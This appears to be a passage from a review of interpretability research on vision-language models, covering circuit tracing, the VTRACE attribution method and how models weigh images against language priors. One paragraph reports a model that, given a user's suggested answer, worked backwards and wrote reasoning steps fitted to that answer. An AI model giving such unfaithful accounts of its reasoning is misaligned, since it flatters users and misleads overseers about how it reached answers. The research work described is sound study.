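In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Gemma 3 4B, an open multimodal model. They gave it a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet". When they suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those for Earth, the output changed to Earth. The test resembles the Texas swap, except that they ran it on the substitute rather than on Gemma itself. The result therefore supports their reading of the substitute but doesn't show whether Gemma works the same way.

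Yang and colleagues also traced an error in which the model gave five as the number of fingers on a six-fingered hand. General "hand" features strongly activated "five", while the features for "six" stayed weak. An input map that highlighted the hand would be correct, but it wouldn't show whether the model had counted the fingers or assumed that a hand has five. This is only one example, and they acknowledge that relying on manual analysis makes it hard to measure how well the method performs.

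As a control, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, asked the same model questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" and attached an irrelevant photograph. The graphs contained very few connections from the photograph to the answer, as they should. Removing the highest-scoring patches also barely changed the answer, but that would be true of any patches if the photograph didn't matter.

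The researchers also tried to detect hallucinations from the shape of the graphs, using measures such as path length. On 150 answers, they reached an AUC of 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) similarly reports that when models answer from retrieved documents, correct answers tend to have deeper and better-connected graphs than unfaithful ones. The shape of a graph may help flag errors, but an AUC of 0.68 is too low to judge a single answer reliably.

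### Following written steps back to the picture

The steps a model writes out may or may not be the ones it used. For the square root of 0.64, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku did calculate the root of 64. But when a user suggested an answer to a problem involving the cosine of 23,423, the graph showed that the model worked backwards from the suggestion to choose an intermediate value that would lead to it.

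When the written steps do matter, evidence from an image can reach the answer through them. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a picture with an officer's cap in *Tracing the Evidence*. Words in the model's reasoning, such as "wearing" and "badge", influenced the answer. The cap ranked 164th among 176 image patches by its direct influence on the answer. Following only the strongest path through the reasoning raised it to 51st, and adding up all the paths raised it to 2nd.

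The VTRACE method begins by scoring the direct influence of every token on every later one. It compares what the earlier token sends through attention with the total update that the later token receives, and gives a high score if the two point in the same direction. It first subtracts the average for all image tokens or all text tokens, so that the score reflects what is specific to that token. It discards negative scores.

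If W is the table of direct scores, scaled so that the largest is 1, the total over all paths is

R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + …

W² covers paths with two links, W³ covers paths with three, and γ sets the weight of longer paths. The sum is finite because tokens can influence only later tokens.

Suppose the cap has a direct score of 0.02 for the answer, 0.5 for "badge" and 0.4 for "wearing". "Badge" has a score of 0.6 for the answer and "wearing" has 0.5. With γ equal to 1, and no link between the two words, the cap's total is

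0.02 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.52.

VTRACE then raises a token's score further if earlier tokens fed into it. To put image and text on a common scale, it masks the image, the prompt and both together, and records how far the log-probability of the response falls each time. If the falls are 2, 6 and 10, the image's Shapley value is (2 + 10 − 6) / 2 = 3 and the prompt's is (6 + 10 − 2) / 2 = 7, so VTRACE rescales the patch scores to give the image 30% of the total. This restores some of the information that separate min-max scaling discards, although a share still doesn't show whether the total effect was large or small.

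Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven other methods on six sets of visual reasoning questions. When image and text were ranked together, VTRACE improved the average insertion score by 7.1% and the deletion score by 18.0%. Most of the benefit comes from the indirect paths, since counting only direct influence lowered the insertion score from 0.610 to 0.470, whereas leaving out the common scale lowered it only to 0.602.

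These tests show that VTRACE ranks the inputs well, but they don't show that the model used the paths VTRACE found, because the researchers removed only parts of the image and prompt, not reasoning steps. Multiplying scores along a path is also justified only if the influence of "badge" on the answer came from the cap, and the answer might have depended on something else about the word. Replacing "badge" with "apron" in the reasoning, while keeping the picture the same, would test that step directly. Since VTRACE scores only tokens, it can't reveal a step that the model never wrote, such as "Texas".

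### Weighing the picture against an expectation

Another hidden step occurs when a picture contradicts what a model expects. A model may answer that a pirate has a parrot on his shoulder when the picture shows an eagle. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, studied such conflicts in eleven open models. They measured

margin = logit(answer the image supports) − logit(answer the prior supports).

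On the main set of images, the models chose the answer that matched the image between 64% and 82% of the time. They did so more often when the image was clearer and when the language prior, measured by asking without an image, was weaker. Each factor had an independent effect on the log-odds in ten of the eleven models. Together they explained only 3% to 10% of the variation, so they can't predict individual answers.

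The image's influence came mainly from the object that contradicted the prior. Blurring only that object lowered the average margin by 0.59 to 1.91 logits, depending on the model, while greying out an equal area elsewhere changed it by at most 0.13. When the whole image was blurred, restoring only the object raised the share of answers that followed the image by 10 to 35 percentage points.

To trace this evidence through the network, the researchers ran each model on a colour picture and overwrote some of its activations with those from a greyscale copy. The margin fell when they overwrote the image positions in early layers, or the position that produces the answer in late layers. The changeover came between 53% and 74% of the way through the network. Some changeover is inevitable because information from the image must reach the answer position, so only its location is informative. Because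 only the picture differed between the runs, this is better evidence about the image's role than steering alone or the activity measurements from which Guo and colleagues attributed object hallucinations to language priors.

A small set of attention heads carries much of the evidence into the answer. In seven of the eight model designs, disabling 20 of these heads reversed 4% to 25% of the answers that had followed the image, while disabling random heads from the same layers reversed at most 6.5%. Strengthening the same heads corrected 12% to 33% of the answers that had followed the prior, but on a second set of images it worked better than strengthening random heads in only five of nine models. Sharpening an already clear object didn't help.

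The models used the same route when the picture agreed with the prior, so there doesn't seem to be a special mechanism for conflicts. The object's importance also depends on the type of question. In the three models tested, turning the object grey had about as much effect as turning everything else grey on yes/no questions about ordinary photographs.

The margin can show an effect of the picture that isn't visible in the model's answer. Suppose the margin for "eagle" over "parrot" is −3.0 without the picture and −0.5 with it. The picture moved the margin 2.5 logits towards "eagle", but the prior was stronger, so the model answers "parrot" both times. If the margin had stayed at −3.0, the answer would have been the same, but the picture would have had no net effect on the margin. An attribution map for "parrot" that discards negative scores could not distinguish these cases, because the eagle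 is evidence against "parrot".
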